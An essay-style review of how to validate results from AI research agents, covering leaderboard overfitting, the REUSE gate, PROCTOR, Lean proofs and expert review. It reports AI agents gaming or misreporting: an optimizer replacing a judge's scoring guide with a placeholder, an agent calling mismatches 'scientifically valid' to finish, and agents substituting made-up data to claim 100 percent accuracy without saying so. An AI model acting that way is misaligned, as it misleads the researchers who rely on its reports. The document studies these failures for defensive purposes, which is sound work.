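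With a margin of 0.01, a score between 0 and 1 can improve at most about a hundred times, however many submissions there are. Nearly all the answers are therefore "no change", which keeps the number of possible sequences of answers small. Blum and Hardt prove that, with $k$ submissions and $n$ cases, the error in the best score is at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. On a leaderboard that shows every score, the error can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

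They also describe an attack that produces this faster growth. An entrant submits random guesses at the hidden labels, keeps those that score above 50 percent, and takes their majority vote for each label. Each kept guess agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels, a thousand guesses raise the vote's score to about 61 percent, while its accuracy on other cases stays at 50 percent.

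This attack uses only one bit per submission, so switching from scores to yes-or-no answers is not enough to stop it. Its success depends on how often the answer is yes. Against a fixed bar of one half, about half the random guesses pass. The Ladder raises the bar after every success, so the number of successes grows only with the logarithm of the number of guesses. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the attack gained little against the Ladder.

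Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a competition on the site Kaggle. The Ladder changed a few places in the top ten, but only between entries too close for a statistical test to separate. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition. The replay couldn't show whether the Ladder protects against overfitting, because hardly any had occurred in that competition. The version they tested sets its own margin with a significance test that they call "primarily heuristic", so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

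An entrant with several accounts can get around the limit. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same should apply when someone runs eight agents against one test, tracks each one's best score separately and lets them share what they learn.

### REUSE: a guarantee for every accepted change

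The Ladder limits the error in a score, but a research loop usually only has to determine whether a change is better than the version it would replace. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate for that decision called REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution). It is designed to guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every change the gate promotes (accepts as the new current version) over a whole run is a real improvement.

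They distinguish three sources of false promotion:

- Selection within a round, which produces the winner's curse.
- Repeated testing, since one of two hundred tests may well err even if each seldom does.
- Adaptive dependence, their name for the effect of adaptive reuse.

Selection and repeated testing would cause errors even if every round had fresh data, and statisticians have long corrected for these errors by adjusting for the number of tests. The usual corrections assume that nobody used knowledge of the test data to design the candidates, so they don't cover adaptive dependence.

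REUSE starts from decision-only feedback. In each round the agent proposes $K$ candidates, and the gate compares each with the current version on the same $n$ tasks. The agent learns only which candidate the gate promoted, if any, and receives no scores or list of failed tasks. The agent can study a separate search set in full detail.

The comparison is a paired sign test. On a pass/fail benchmark, it uses only the tasks that one version passes and the other fails, because the rest don't show which version is better. Let $m$ be the number of these tasks, and $n_+$ the number that the candidate wins. If the candidate is no better, it wins each one with probability at most one half. The p-value is therefore the chance of at least $n_+$ heads in $m$ flips of a fair coin.

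The remaining problem is how small the p-value has to be. Suppose that $p$ promotions have occurred before round $t$. They can have fallen in any $p$ of the $t-1$ earlier rounds, and each time any of $K$ candidates can have won, which makes $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories. Every history leads to its own $K$ candidates, so the number of different comparisons that could come up at this point is $N_{t,p} = \binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}$. REUSE allows each of them an error probability of

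$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{N_{t,p}} \cdot w_t \cdot v_p,$$

where $w_t = \frac{1}{t(t+1)}$ and $v_p = \frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}$. The weight $w_t$ spreads the budget over the rounds, and $v_p$ spreads it over the possible numbers of promotions.

To see that the total stays within $\alpha$, multiply each allowance by the number of comparisons that share it. The factor $N_{t,p}$ cancels, which leaves $\alpha w_t v_p$ for each pair of $t$ and $p$. Both sets of weights add up to 1 over an endless run, since $\frac{1}{t(t+1)} = \frac{1}{t} - \frac{1}{t+1}$ and neighbouring terms cancel. Hence

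$$\sum_{t\ge 1}\sum_{p=0}^{t-1} N_{t,p}\,\delta_{t,p} \;=\; \alpha\sum_{t\ge 1} w_t\sum_{p=0}^{t-1} v_p \;\le\; \alpha.$$

So with probability at least $1-\alpha$, no comparison goes wrong under any history the agent could have produced, including the one that occurred. The theorem assumes that the test tasks are an independent random sample, that nothing about them influenced the agent or the starting version, and that the test reveals only promotion decisions. It makes no assumption about how the agent thinks or how long it searches.

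REUSE also keeps a running lower bound on the total improvement. Sun and colleagues split each allowance equally between the sign test and this bound.

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a single candidate, the allowance in round 1 is $0.05/4 = 0.0125$, because there have been no promotions and both weights are one half. The sign test's share is 0.00625. If the two versions disagree on 20 tasks, a candidate with 16 wins has a p-value of 0.0059 and passes. With 15 wins, the p-value is 0.021 and the candidate fails.

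By round 10, after two promotions and with four candidates per round, the standard is far stricter. The two promotions can have fallen in $\binom{9}{2} = 36$ pairs of rounds, and $4^3 = 64$ accounts for the choice of candidates. The sign test's share is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.05}{110 \times 12 \times 36 \times 64} \approx 8.2\times 10^{-9}.$$

A candidate that wins every disagreement now needs 27 of them, because 26 heads in a row are still too likely. The relative difference shrinks with more disagreements. Out of 100, a candidate needs 63 wins in the first case and 78 in the second.

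### The experiment on forest data

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a public dataset of forest patches, where the task was to tell one type of tree cover from six others. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) proposed up to eight changes to the settings of a conventional classifier. Each run reused one test of 2,000 or 10,000 cases throughout. Sun and colleagues made 30 runs at each test size and checked every promotion on 50,000 other cases that no method had used. They counted a promotion as false if it brought no improvement on those cases.

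They compared REUSE with seven other rules. Five promoted the candidate with the largest gain on the test and differed in which earlier version the model worked from. The sixth resembled *PACE* (2026), which tests each change against the current version. PACE controls the error of each decision but explicitly does not control the error of the whole run. The seventh, the Bonferroni rule, is a standard correction that divided the 5 percent equally among the 1,600 comparisons a run could contain. The table shows some of the results for the test of 2,000 cases. The last two columns give the final version's real improvement over the starting version and how much the test overstated it, both in percentage points.

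| Rule | Promotions | False | Improvement | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score wins, working from the current version | 390 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Best score wins, working from one of the top four | 429 | 89 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Each comparison at 5 percent (as in PACE) | 193 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni | 38 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

The share of false promotions fell from as much as 20.7 percent (89 of 429) to zero. With 10,000 cases, REUSE again made no false promotions and improved the classifier by 7.19 points, compared with 7.23 for the best rule.

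However, the Bonferroni rule also made no false promotions at either test size, although it ignores adaptive dependence. The experiment therefore doesn't show that counting histories was necessary. REUSE found much larger improvements than Bonferroni on the small test, but most of that advantage probably came from screening drafts before testing them. The other rules tried each round's candidates directly on the test. REUSE first let the model build up a draft on a search set of 20,000 cases, and submitted the draft only when it looked clearly better there. In ten further runs with the same settings, it used the test about four times per run.

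By the fourth such test, after three promotions, REUSE requires a p-value below about 0.00006, which is not very different from Bonferroni's limit of 0.00003. But a draft that combines several good changes can pass a limit that each change would fail alone. With drafts, REUSE made 97 promotions in 30 runs on the small test. When Sun and colleagues removed the drafts and let it test one candidate in every round, it made 30, none of them false.

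The search set was also ten times as large as the smaller test. This is hard to reconcile with an argument based on scarce data, because a researcher with 20,000 cases for the search could seal some of them for testing.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues weakened the screening before REUSE by cutting the search set to 500 cases and letting through any draft that looked even slightly better on it. In ten runs on a test of 10,000 cases, REUSE accepted 47 candidates, all real improvements, and rejected all nine that were no better than the current version. A loop that accepted every draft made six false promotions. So REUSE does catch bad changes when the earlier screening is weak, although the final versions were about equally good with and without it.

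The false promotions did little damage in the main experiment too. The rule that made 75 of them produced a final classifier as good as REUSE's, so REUSE had no advantage here for someone who wants only the best final classifier. It is more useful to someone who needs to know which changes worked, for instance to apply them to a larger model.

All of this evidence comes from one table of data and one small model that chose from a fixed list of settings. Agents that rewrite code can make many more kinds of change, and Sun and colleagues leave coding tasks to future work.

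### What rationing costs

Such limited feedback hides why a candidate failed. A "no" from REUSE may mean that the change was harmful, made no difference, or helped too little to prove. An agent that could see the failed tasks might find a simple bug and fix it in the next round. The usual reply is that the agent should diagnose failures on the search set. In the Covertype experiment, the model received its accuracy on that set and its error rates on 14 subgroups. This works if the search set contains the same kinds of failure as the test. If a failure occurs only on the test, the agent can keep proposing changes with the same defect without learning what is wrong.

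The restriction covers people too. The theorem no longer applies if a researcher reads the failed test tasks and rewrites the agent's instructions, or restarts a failed run on the same test with a new 5 percent budget.

Late improvements are hard to certify because the required evidence grows with every round and promotion, while most loops find their large gains early. Sun and colleagues' approximation shows the effect in the worked example. If a candidate and the current version disagree on 10 percent of 2,000 tasks, the smallest gain REUSE can reliably detect is about 2.3 points in round 1 and 4.3 points in round 10. With 10,000 tasks, these thresholds fall to about 1.0 and 1.9 points.

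The running lower bound is also very cautious. In the ten further Covertype runs, REUSE certified an average improvement of 0.74 points when the real one was 6.38. It can support a claim that the system has improved, but it is a poor estimate of how much. (Comparing the latest version directly with the first can give a tighter bound, at the price of a separate error budget.)

Sun and colleagues prove that some of this caution is unavoidable for gates that promote a candidate when its standardized gain exceeds a preset threshold. Their proof describes an adversarial agent that attaches a random quirk, with no real effect on performance, to each genuine improvement. A promotion then reveals that the test happened to favour that quirk. After enough promotions, the agent combines the favoured quirks into a candidate that is no better than the current version but scores well on this test. The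 gate accepts that candidate unless the threshold has risen fast enough with the number of promotions, even though the agent has seen only the gate's decisions. The proof uses graded scores and doesn't strictly cover REUSE's own test.

Real agents are seldom so devious, which is an argument for a milder rule. *PACE* reports that a correction across rounds was so cautious that it sometimes missed the real improvement. The Covertype results for the similar rule partly support using a milder one. The rule made up to 1,600 comparisons per run at the 5 percent level but produced only four false promotions in 30 runs, probably because most bad candidates were clearly worse than the current version rather than equal to it. A loop with mostly neutral candidates would be a harder test of the rule.

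Even a perfect guarantee covers only the population the test was drawn from. REUSE guarantees a higher average score on further tasks of the same kind, but the change may still do harm on tasks of another kind. A population can also go out of date, which is a reason to test again later on new data. The cases must also be independent, because a thousand near-copies of ten molecules contain much less evidence than the formula assumes. The theorem doesn't apply if the agent's language model was trained on the test's answers.

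The guarantee also does not cover errors in the scoring program. REUSE's theorem defines a system's true performance as its expected score, so a change that exploits a bug in the scoring program counts as a real improvement. If the bug affects one task in ten, the change consistently scores higher on those tasks, so the sign test gives strong evidence in its favour, and adding tasks would strengthen that evidence.

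## The case for checking a result by a different route

Suppose an agent searches for molecules that block an enzyme, and the laboratory measures blocking as a rise in fluorescence. A molecule that is itself fluorescent will look active even if it doesn't block the enzyme. It will look just as active in a thousand fresh samples, so neither a sealed test nor REUSE would reject it. A mass spectrometer, which weighs the enzyme's products, would expose the mistake because the glow doesn't affect its measurement.

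One part of a measurement error varies from sample to sample, and another part stays the same. Averaging reduces only the first. If $b$ is the constant part and $\sigma$ the spread of the varying part, the typical error of an average over $n$ samples is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}.$$

With $b = 5$ and $\sigma = 40$, the typical error is 6.4 for 100 samples and 5.02 for 10,000, and more data cannot reduce it below 5.

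People who hold this view therefore want an orthogonal check, one that is likely to fail for different reasons than the original method. The blogger kevinbdsouza distinguishes more opinions from more independent evidence in *Keeping AI Scientist Agents Pointed at Reality*. A second model that reads the first agent's log adds a little information. A second agent that starts again from the raw data adds more, and an experiment for which two explanations predict different results can show that one of them is wrong.

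### Recomputing from the raw data

Recomputation means repeating an analysis from the original data without using the first program. It can expose a coding error or a choice that nobody wrote down, but not a fault in the data, because both analyses use the same data.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, had agents recompute a result about the Milky Way. In 2022, Rix and colleagues reported that stars with few heavy elements cluster around the centre of the galaxy, with a spread of about 2.7 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,800 light years). Every run found the clustering, but at first none reproduced the spread. The stated selection rules also gave nearly 30,000 stars, while the original analysis used between 18,000 and 20,000.

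The published method left three choices open: which of three definitions of the sample to use, whether to leave out the sky close to the galactic plane, and whether to correct a known offset in the Gaia satellite's measurements. Wang and colleagues specified all $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ combinations in advance and ran every one. All twelve analyses were defensible, and they gave spreads from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, including one of about 2.70.

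Gaia measures parallax, the tiny yearly shift in a star's apparent position as the Earth orbits the sun. Distance in kiloparsecs is one divided by parallax in milliarcseconds, so a small offset in parallax greatly changes the calculated distance of a faraway star. A star with a measured parallax of 0.10 milliarcseconds appears to be 10 kiloparsecs away, but a correction of +0.02 reduces that to 8.3. The agents had read about this correction in a paper by Rix and colleagues, but they didn't connect it with the later distance calculation until they saw from the twelve runs how much it changed the answer.

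The match with 2.70 is weak evidence that the agents had recovered the original method. Twelve estimates spaced evenly over that range would lie about 0.12 kiloparsecs apart, so one would fall within about 0.06 of almost any published value. A better reason to prefer the matching analysis is its offset correction, which astronomers had justified separately. Recomputation supported the clustering firmly and the exact spread much less.

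Wang and colleagues also tried to reproduce thirteen astronomy papers from *Nature* and found that eleven left at least one such choice open. A recomputation may therefore fail because the agent made a mistake or because the paper is incomplete. Their own manuscript is incomplete too, with placeholders for the model names and settings, the number of runs and the link to the code.

Releasing a research agent's code and a full record of its runs can remove most of this ambiguity. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined the public record of 24 research systems. Twenty had released code, but only nine had released the random seeds or execution logs that would let someone reproduce a run. They didn't test whether the released code worked.

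### Fixed rules

A program can check some requirements the same way every time. AlphaTensor, a system that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, accepts a method only if the algebra is correct. Neither the agent's explanation nor the number of earlier attempts affects such a check.

Most scientific claims are not easy to check completely, but simple rules can still catch gross failures. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote an LLM judge's instructions to bring its ratings of computer code closer to human ones. In one round, the optimizer replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the evaluation program filled the gaps with a default of 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the human average, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop kept the placeholder. A rule that rejects any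 output without ratings would have prevented this.

Wahi's remedy is a system called PROCTOR, with five layers of protection:

- Agents run in sealed environments that contain no answers.
- No single component can both propose a change and apply it.
- Fixed rules check every change, and their rejection overrides approval by an LLM judge.
- A frozen held-out set stays hidden from the agents that write the changes.
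- The test includes canary cases, which no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

The system applies a change only if it passes both the fixed rules and the judge, and keeps it only if the pass rate on the training cases does not fall. The judge cannot override the rules, which matters because a persuasive explanation can mislead a language model but has no effect on a fixed rule.

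The rules catch only failures that someone has anticipated. In another of Wahi's cases, a wrong label in the reference data led the optimizer to delete correct instructions, and no rule about format would catch that error. PROCTOR gives the optimizer the exact reason a rule rejected its change and allows it three attempts. This helps the optimizer fix mistakes, but Wahi acknowledges that repeated attempts can teach it to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task better.

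The evidence comes from contract review, legal compliance and code quality, with 9 to 100 cases per test. Wahi catalogued failures in a working system and didn't compare PROCTOR with a version that lacked particular layers. The cases show that such failures happen, but not how many each layer prevents or how well the layers would work in science.

### Comparing scientific software with a reference

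The obvious way to check a rewritten scientific program is often to compare it with the old one. In July 2026 OpenAI published *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues on eight projects in which researchers used coding agents to repair, speed up or replace scientific software, mostly in biology. They found that the agents worked best when the researchers could compare the output with an external reference. The agents' own reports of success were unreliable. In one project, an agent noticed small differences from the original tools and declared them "scientifically valid" so that it could finish.

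A comparison can show that two things disagree without showing which is wrong. One team was building HelixForge, a program that inserts known mutations into real DNA sequencing data so that others can test mutation-finding software. An audit of whether the edited data were balanced between the two strands of DNA reported a fault. The agents changed the program in response, but the fault was in the audit, where the method used to thin out the data had created a false alarm.

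This is a serious risk in a research loop, because an agent that treats every failed check as a fault in its own work will damage sound code until the faulty check passes. The team concluded that someone must first establish whether the program or the test is wrong. A practical way is to run the check on one example known to be good and another known to be bad. The faulty audit would have rejected the good example.

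Matching an old program's output can also preserve its mistakes. BamSurgeon, the tool that HelixForge replaced, left a telltale pattern in nearly every read (short piece of sequence) that it edited. An agent rewarded for exact agreement would have had to reproduce that pattern.

Another team used agents to rewrite *bayesm*, a package for Bayesian statistics, and to add new sampling methods, which draw thousands of plausible values for each unknown quantity in a model. The team compared the new methods' averages with those of an established sampler and allowed a difference of up to a quarter of a standard deviation. The new methods passed this check on the first model, although they contained two bugs.

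One bug inverted the step sizes, so the sampler took small steps where it needed large ones. This hardly mattered in the first model because all its quantities had about the same spread. In a second model, one quantity's spread was about nine times that of the others, and the sampler did not converge.

The other bug biased an estimate of how certain quantities varied together, and the comparison of averages missed it. Simulation-based calibration found it. This method doesn't need an old program:

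1. Draw a "true" value $\theta$ from the model's prior distribution, which describes what is plausible before seeing any data.
2. Use the model to simulate data from $\theta$.
3. Give the sampler only the simulated data and have it draw $L$ plausible values.
4. Record the rank of $\theta$ among those values.
5. Repeat with new values of $\theta$.

If the sampler is correct and its draws are independent, $\theta$ is statistically indistinguishable from the $L$ draws, so each of its $L+1$ possible ranks among them is equally likely. In the *bayesm* rewrite, the ranks were skewed to one side. After a correction, they were consistent with a uniform distribution.

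The two checks are orthogonal because comparing averages assumes that the established sampler is right, while calibration relies on simulated data with a known answer. But calibration tests only whether the sampler solves the stated model, not whether the model describes real customers, patients or cells.

OpenAI staff were among the contributors, and the teams wrote their own case studies after finishing the work. Li and colleagues didn't independently reproduce every result. The report is therefore weak evidence of how often agents make such errors, although it describes the errors specifically enough to be convincing.

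### Formal proof

Mathematics has the strongest automatic validator. In the programming language Lean, a person or model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel would accept an invalid proof only if the kernel contained a mistake, no matter how long the proof is or how unreliable the person or model that wrote it.

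On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model under one fixed procedure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they formed 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. About 42 percent of the main results had Lean versions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

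A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The company said it had found the problems in an internal audit. Fakti.bg also cites a Retraction Watch report that a company representative said about half of the results were released without full verification.

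A complete Lean proof can't contain a step that depends on a wrong sign. None of these outlets reports whether the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean versions, so the withdrawals aren't evidence against Lean, but they show why unformalized results need a different kind of check. Formalizing a proof doesn't have to take longer than finding it. OpenAI said its model spent about 88 hours on the solution and 17 on formalization and verification for an earlier claim about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

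After Lean accepts a proof, the main remaining question is whether the formal statement is the intended one. For example, Lean's standard mathematical library gives the value 0 to any infinite sum that doesn't converge. The series $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ grows without limit, yet Lean will accept a proof that its sum is at most 1. The proof is valid under the library's definition, but a mathematician would read the statement as a claim that the series converges, which is false.

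A theorem can also be empty because its assumptions contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows and Lean accepts the proof. An author can guard against this by proving separately that at least one object satisfies the assumptions. Lean can also list the axioms a proof depends on, which shows whether the proof uses an extra assumption or a placeholder for a missing step.

The formal statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so an expert can check it in less time. But it may rest on many definitions, and new ones need the most care, especially if the agent wrote them. If the same model writes both the argument and the formal statement, it may carry one misunderstanding of the problem into both. OpenAI used one model this way in an earlier release of ten results. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company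 as explaining that its model formalized each argument after finding it.

In a research loop, someone other than the agent should settle the formal statement before the search starts. If the agent can change the statement after each failure, it can get a valid proof by weakening the theorem until it is easy to prove.

A correct theorem may still be old or unimportant, and a correct proof may be unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a writer reports that a senior colleague found one of the manuscripts unintelligible, although it concerned one of his favourite problems. Certifying such a proof in Lean would not help him learn anything from it.

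### A second predictor or simulator

Most fields have no proof checker, and an experiment may take months. A second predictor, such as another program that estimates how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, gives an answer in seconds. If the two predictors disagree about a molecule, at least one of them is wrong and the molecule is worth a closer look, but agreement is harder to interpret.

Two predictors with different designs may have learned from the same measurements. Ning and colleagues found that public chemistry databases copy from one another, so predictors trained on different databases can still repeat the same faulty measurement. Language models that review the same result can also share mistakes. A simulation based on physical laws is a better check on a predictor trained on data, because the simulation can be right where the data are wrong.

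A simulator has its own simplifications, though, and kevinbdsouza warns that an agent may gradually learn the simulator's quirks. In OpenAI's field report, Shringarpure used an agent to speed up *hifiasm*, a program that pieces together genomes from DNA fragments. The final version ran 25.1 percent faster on simulated data that the agent hadn't used during development. It ran only 14.7 percent faster on real human data, so the simulated test had overstated the improvement even though it was held out.

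Earlier in that project, the agent proposed giving data structures a fixed size to suit the small development dataset. Tests on more simulated datasets of the same size would have supported the change, but a larger dataset showed the problem.

### A second instrument and the dispute over A-Lab

A check that uses a real instrument isn't orthogonal if the software that interprets the readings shares an assumption with the method under test. This was the central issue in the dispute over A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California. In 2023 Szymanski and colleagues reported that the lab had made dozens of inorganic compounds predicted by computer calculations. Robots mixed and heated powders, and an instrument measured how the product scattered X-rays. Software then analyzed the pattern to determine whether the lab had made its target and whether it should try another recipe.

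In 2024 Leeman and colleagues examined the reported products and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that automated analysis of such X-ray patterns was not yet reliable and that the predictions had neglected disorder. The calculations gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real materials two elements often share positions at random. A product that the software identified as a new, ordered compound could therefore be a known, disordered one.

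If that criticism is right, the X-ray analysis was only partly independent of the prediction. The measurement was physical, but the software compared it with the pattern expected from an ordered structure, and assuming that order was what had made the target look new. Repeating the X-ray measurement would not have helped. A chemical analysis would have helped little, because the ordered and disordered versions can contain the same elements in the same proportions. Neutron scattering might have distinguished them, since neutrons can tell apart some elements that look almost identical to X-rays.

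Ding and colleagues draw the narrower lesson from the episode that the lab's success depended on trustworthy identification of its products. Leeman and colleagues contested the identity and novelty of the products, so the dispute does not show that the robots failed to make anything.

### Experiments inside the loop

Physical checks can judge the final result or guide the search itself. In their survey, Ding and colleagues looked for checks that guide the search. They counted a research loop as externally validated only if a physical measurement or an independent checker decided whether a result changed the next hypothesis. If the system's own score decided this, they called the loop mechanical.

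Nine of the 24 systems fed their results back into the next step. Seven of these had mechanical loops, and an eighth claimed a closed loop without enough public evidence to confirm it. The only externally validated one was CAMEO, a materials-research system from 2020 that doesn't use a language model. In CAMEO, a measurement on a real material determines which experiment comes next. None of the 22 systems from the era of language models met that standard of external validation.

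MASTER and ChatBattery came close. MASTER, which also works on materials, optimizes a computed score, and a human expert reviews the results after the run. ChatBattery uses laboratory synthesis, but only to confirm the final candidate.

The survey supports a modest conclusion about the systems it covered, which come mostly from computing research, where a loop usually has no physical measurement to draw on. Ding and colleagues also describe theorem-proving agents whose results are accepted only if they pass a proof checker, so their finding doesn't extend to every use of language models in research. A second coder classified ten of the systems and agreed with the first on the level of autonomy for only five. The second coder had read only the abstracts, which may explain some of the disagreement.

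An experiment inside the search loop isn't necessarily a better test than one at the end. It checks the search against real results, which keeps the agent from spending weeks improving a useless score. But the agent can then exploit the experiment's errors, as it can with any score that guides the search. ChatBattery's final synthesis played no part in choosing the candidate, so it is the cleaner test of that candidate. A laboratory that can afford both should use one measurement to guide the search and a different one to judge the outcome.

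### Slow, costly and sometimes wrong

The usual objection is that experiments can't keep up with agents. As kevinbdsouza points out, a laboratory may be able to test five candidates properly while an agent proposes five hundred. He uses "validation debt" to mean the gap between how promising a line of research looks and how much it has really been checked.

Checking results by a different route doesn't require running every test on every candidate. Suppose that five of 500 molecules really work, and that a cheap screen passes all five along with 5 percent of the rest. About 30 molecules pass, including 25 false positives. A slower assay with the same error rate but unrelated errors then needs to test only those 30, and it passes about six, including the five that work. If both assays pass the same false positives, however, the second removes none of them.

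How much effort a check justifies also depends on how the result will be used. A wrong choice during the search may waste a few hours of computing, so a quick check is enough. A claim that will lead to a clinical trial justifies months of laboratory work. Agents can also reduce the effort some checks require by designing better controls or looking for the experiment where two explanations predict the most different results.

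The harder objection is that an experiment can mislead. A chemical reaction may fail because of an impure ingredient, in which case the failure is weak evidence against the theory behind it. Repeating the experiment and including controls, which are samples with a known correct outcome, can expose many such faults, but neither can correct an assay that measures the wrong property. A drug may kill cancer cells in a dish every time and still not help patients. kevinbdsouza notes that good scientists often know from experience which assays are misleading.

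## The case for expert review and outside replication

Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, was using an AI model to predict boiling points, and its predictions repeatedly differed from the values in a widely used reference database. He assumed that the model was wrong, but when he read the original papers, he found that the errors were in the database, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*.

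People who favour expert review argue that every other validator depends on an assumption. Anyone relying on a sealed test assumes that the score measures the right thing, and anyone relying on a proof checker assumes that the formal statement is the intended one. They argue that someone who knows the field must still judge whether the question makes sense, whether the controls rule out other explanations and whether the conclusion follows from the results. Even expert approval is provisional until another group obtains the same result, because the first group may have made choices that nobody noticed or wrote down.

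### Mistakes that a correct experiment can hide

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used reviewers who had already spent months on the questions the agent was given. The team took the central question from each of two papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference but not yet published, so the agent could not look up the answer. Authors of the human papers then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing for a conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

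One question was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a tabular model, such as TabPFN, no longer resemble its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional GPU credit and web access. The researchers stepped in only to fix a software fault, extend the original five-day deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

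The reviewers gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign of faked or hidden results. Their reasoning was weaker. The TabPFN agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap." Rerunning the experiments would have confirmed the numbers without exposing the mistake. David Africa objected that the agent behind the personas paper seemed to have hand-picked its five main traits and that one of its measures might be circular.

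AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections during the runs, and the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. But the AI reviews listed the fatal faults among many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The experts' main advantage was knowing which faults mattered most. It is unknown whether the AI reviews could recognize good work, since a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right both times.

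Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, twelve collaborators surveyed beforehand had given a median chance of 30 percent that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, so the result was not certain in advance. A repeat of the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same faults, although that agent found a dataset in which the shift had occurred naturally.

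Experts who check an agent's statements one at a time can show where its reasoning starts to fail. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Edison Scientific that takes a dataset and a broad question, works for up to 12 hours and writes reports in which every statement cites code or a paper. Scientists evaluated 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or citations behind them. They marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it or find support in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different result.

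The reviewers supported 79.4 percent of the statements. They supported 85.5 percent of those about data analysis and 82.1 percent of those about the literature, but only 57.9 percent of syntheses, which interpret the two together. These percentages fit 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. With only 19 syntheses, the true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 77 percent, and the reports were ones the developers considered representative. Still, a lower rate for syntheses is to be expected, because an interpretation can be wrong even when every fact behind it is right.

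In one run, Kosmos analysed brain chemistry in mice whose bodies had cooled. Its results closely matched an unpublished human analysis of the same data, and both concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos also ruled out the possibility that the brains were making new nucleotides from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data couldn't settle this, because the measurements showed how much of each substance was present, not how fast the cells were making it. Another program could have repeated the calculation perfectly without exposing the error.

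### What the manuscript leaves out

Conference reviewers usually judge only the manuscript. In 2025, three papers by *The AI Scientist-v2*, a Sakana system that runs and writes up machine-learning experiments, went through double-blind review at a workshop of the ICLR conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Kirgis and colleagues, who list the case, consider such acceptances weak evidence, partly because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. The number of submissions is public in this case, but one success in three is little evidence of how reliable the system is.

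In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined how this system and another, Agent Laboratory, reach the results they write up. They tested for four pitfalls using an invented task that neither system could have seen in training. The task was to sort sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol".

The first was a preference for easy benchmarks. Each system had to choose four of 20 datasets, which had meaningless names and came in random order. The only clue to a dataset's difficulty was the best previous score on it. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list, whatever they were, in 82 percent of the runs in which it made a choice. *The AI Scientist-v2* chose from the easiest of five groups 47 percent of the time when it could see the previous scores, and 18 percent when it couldn't.

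To detect data leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels. A classifier that hasn't seen those labels shouldn't score above 80 or 70 percent, so a clearly higher score would suggest that the system had used them. Neither *The AI Scientist-v2* nor Agent Laboratory did this in 20 runs. But *The AI Scientist-v2* reported 100 percent accuracy in three runs because it had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with made-up data. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs. Some of the resulting papers didn't mention the change.

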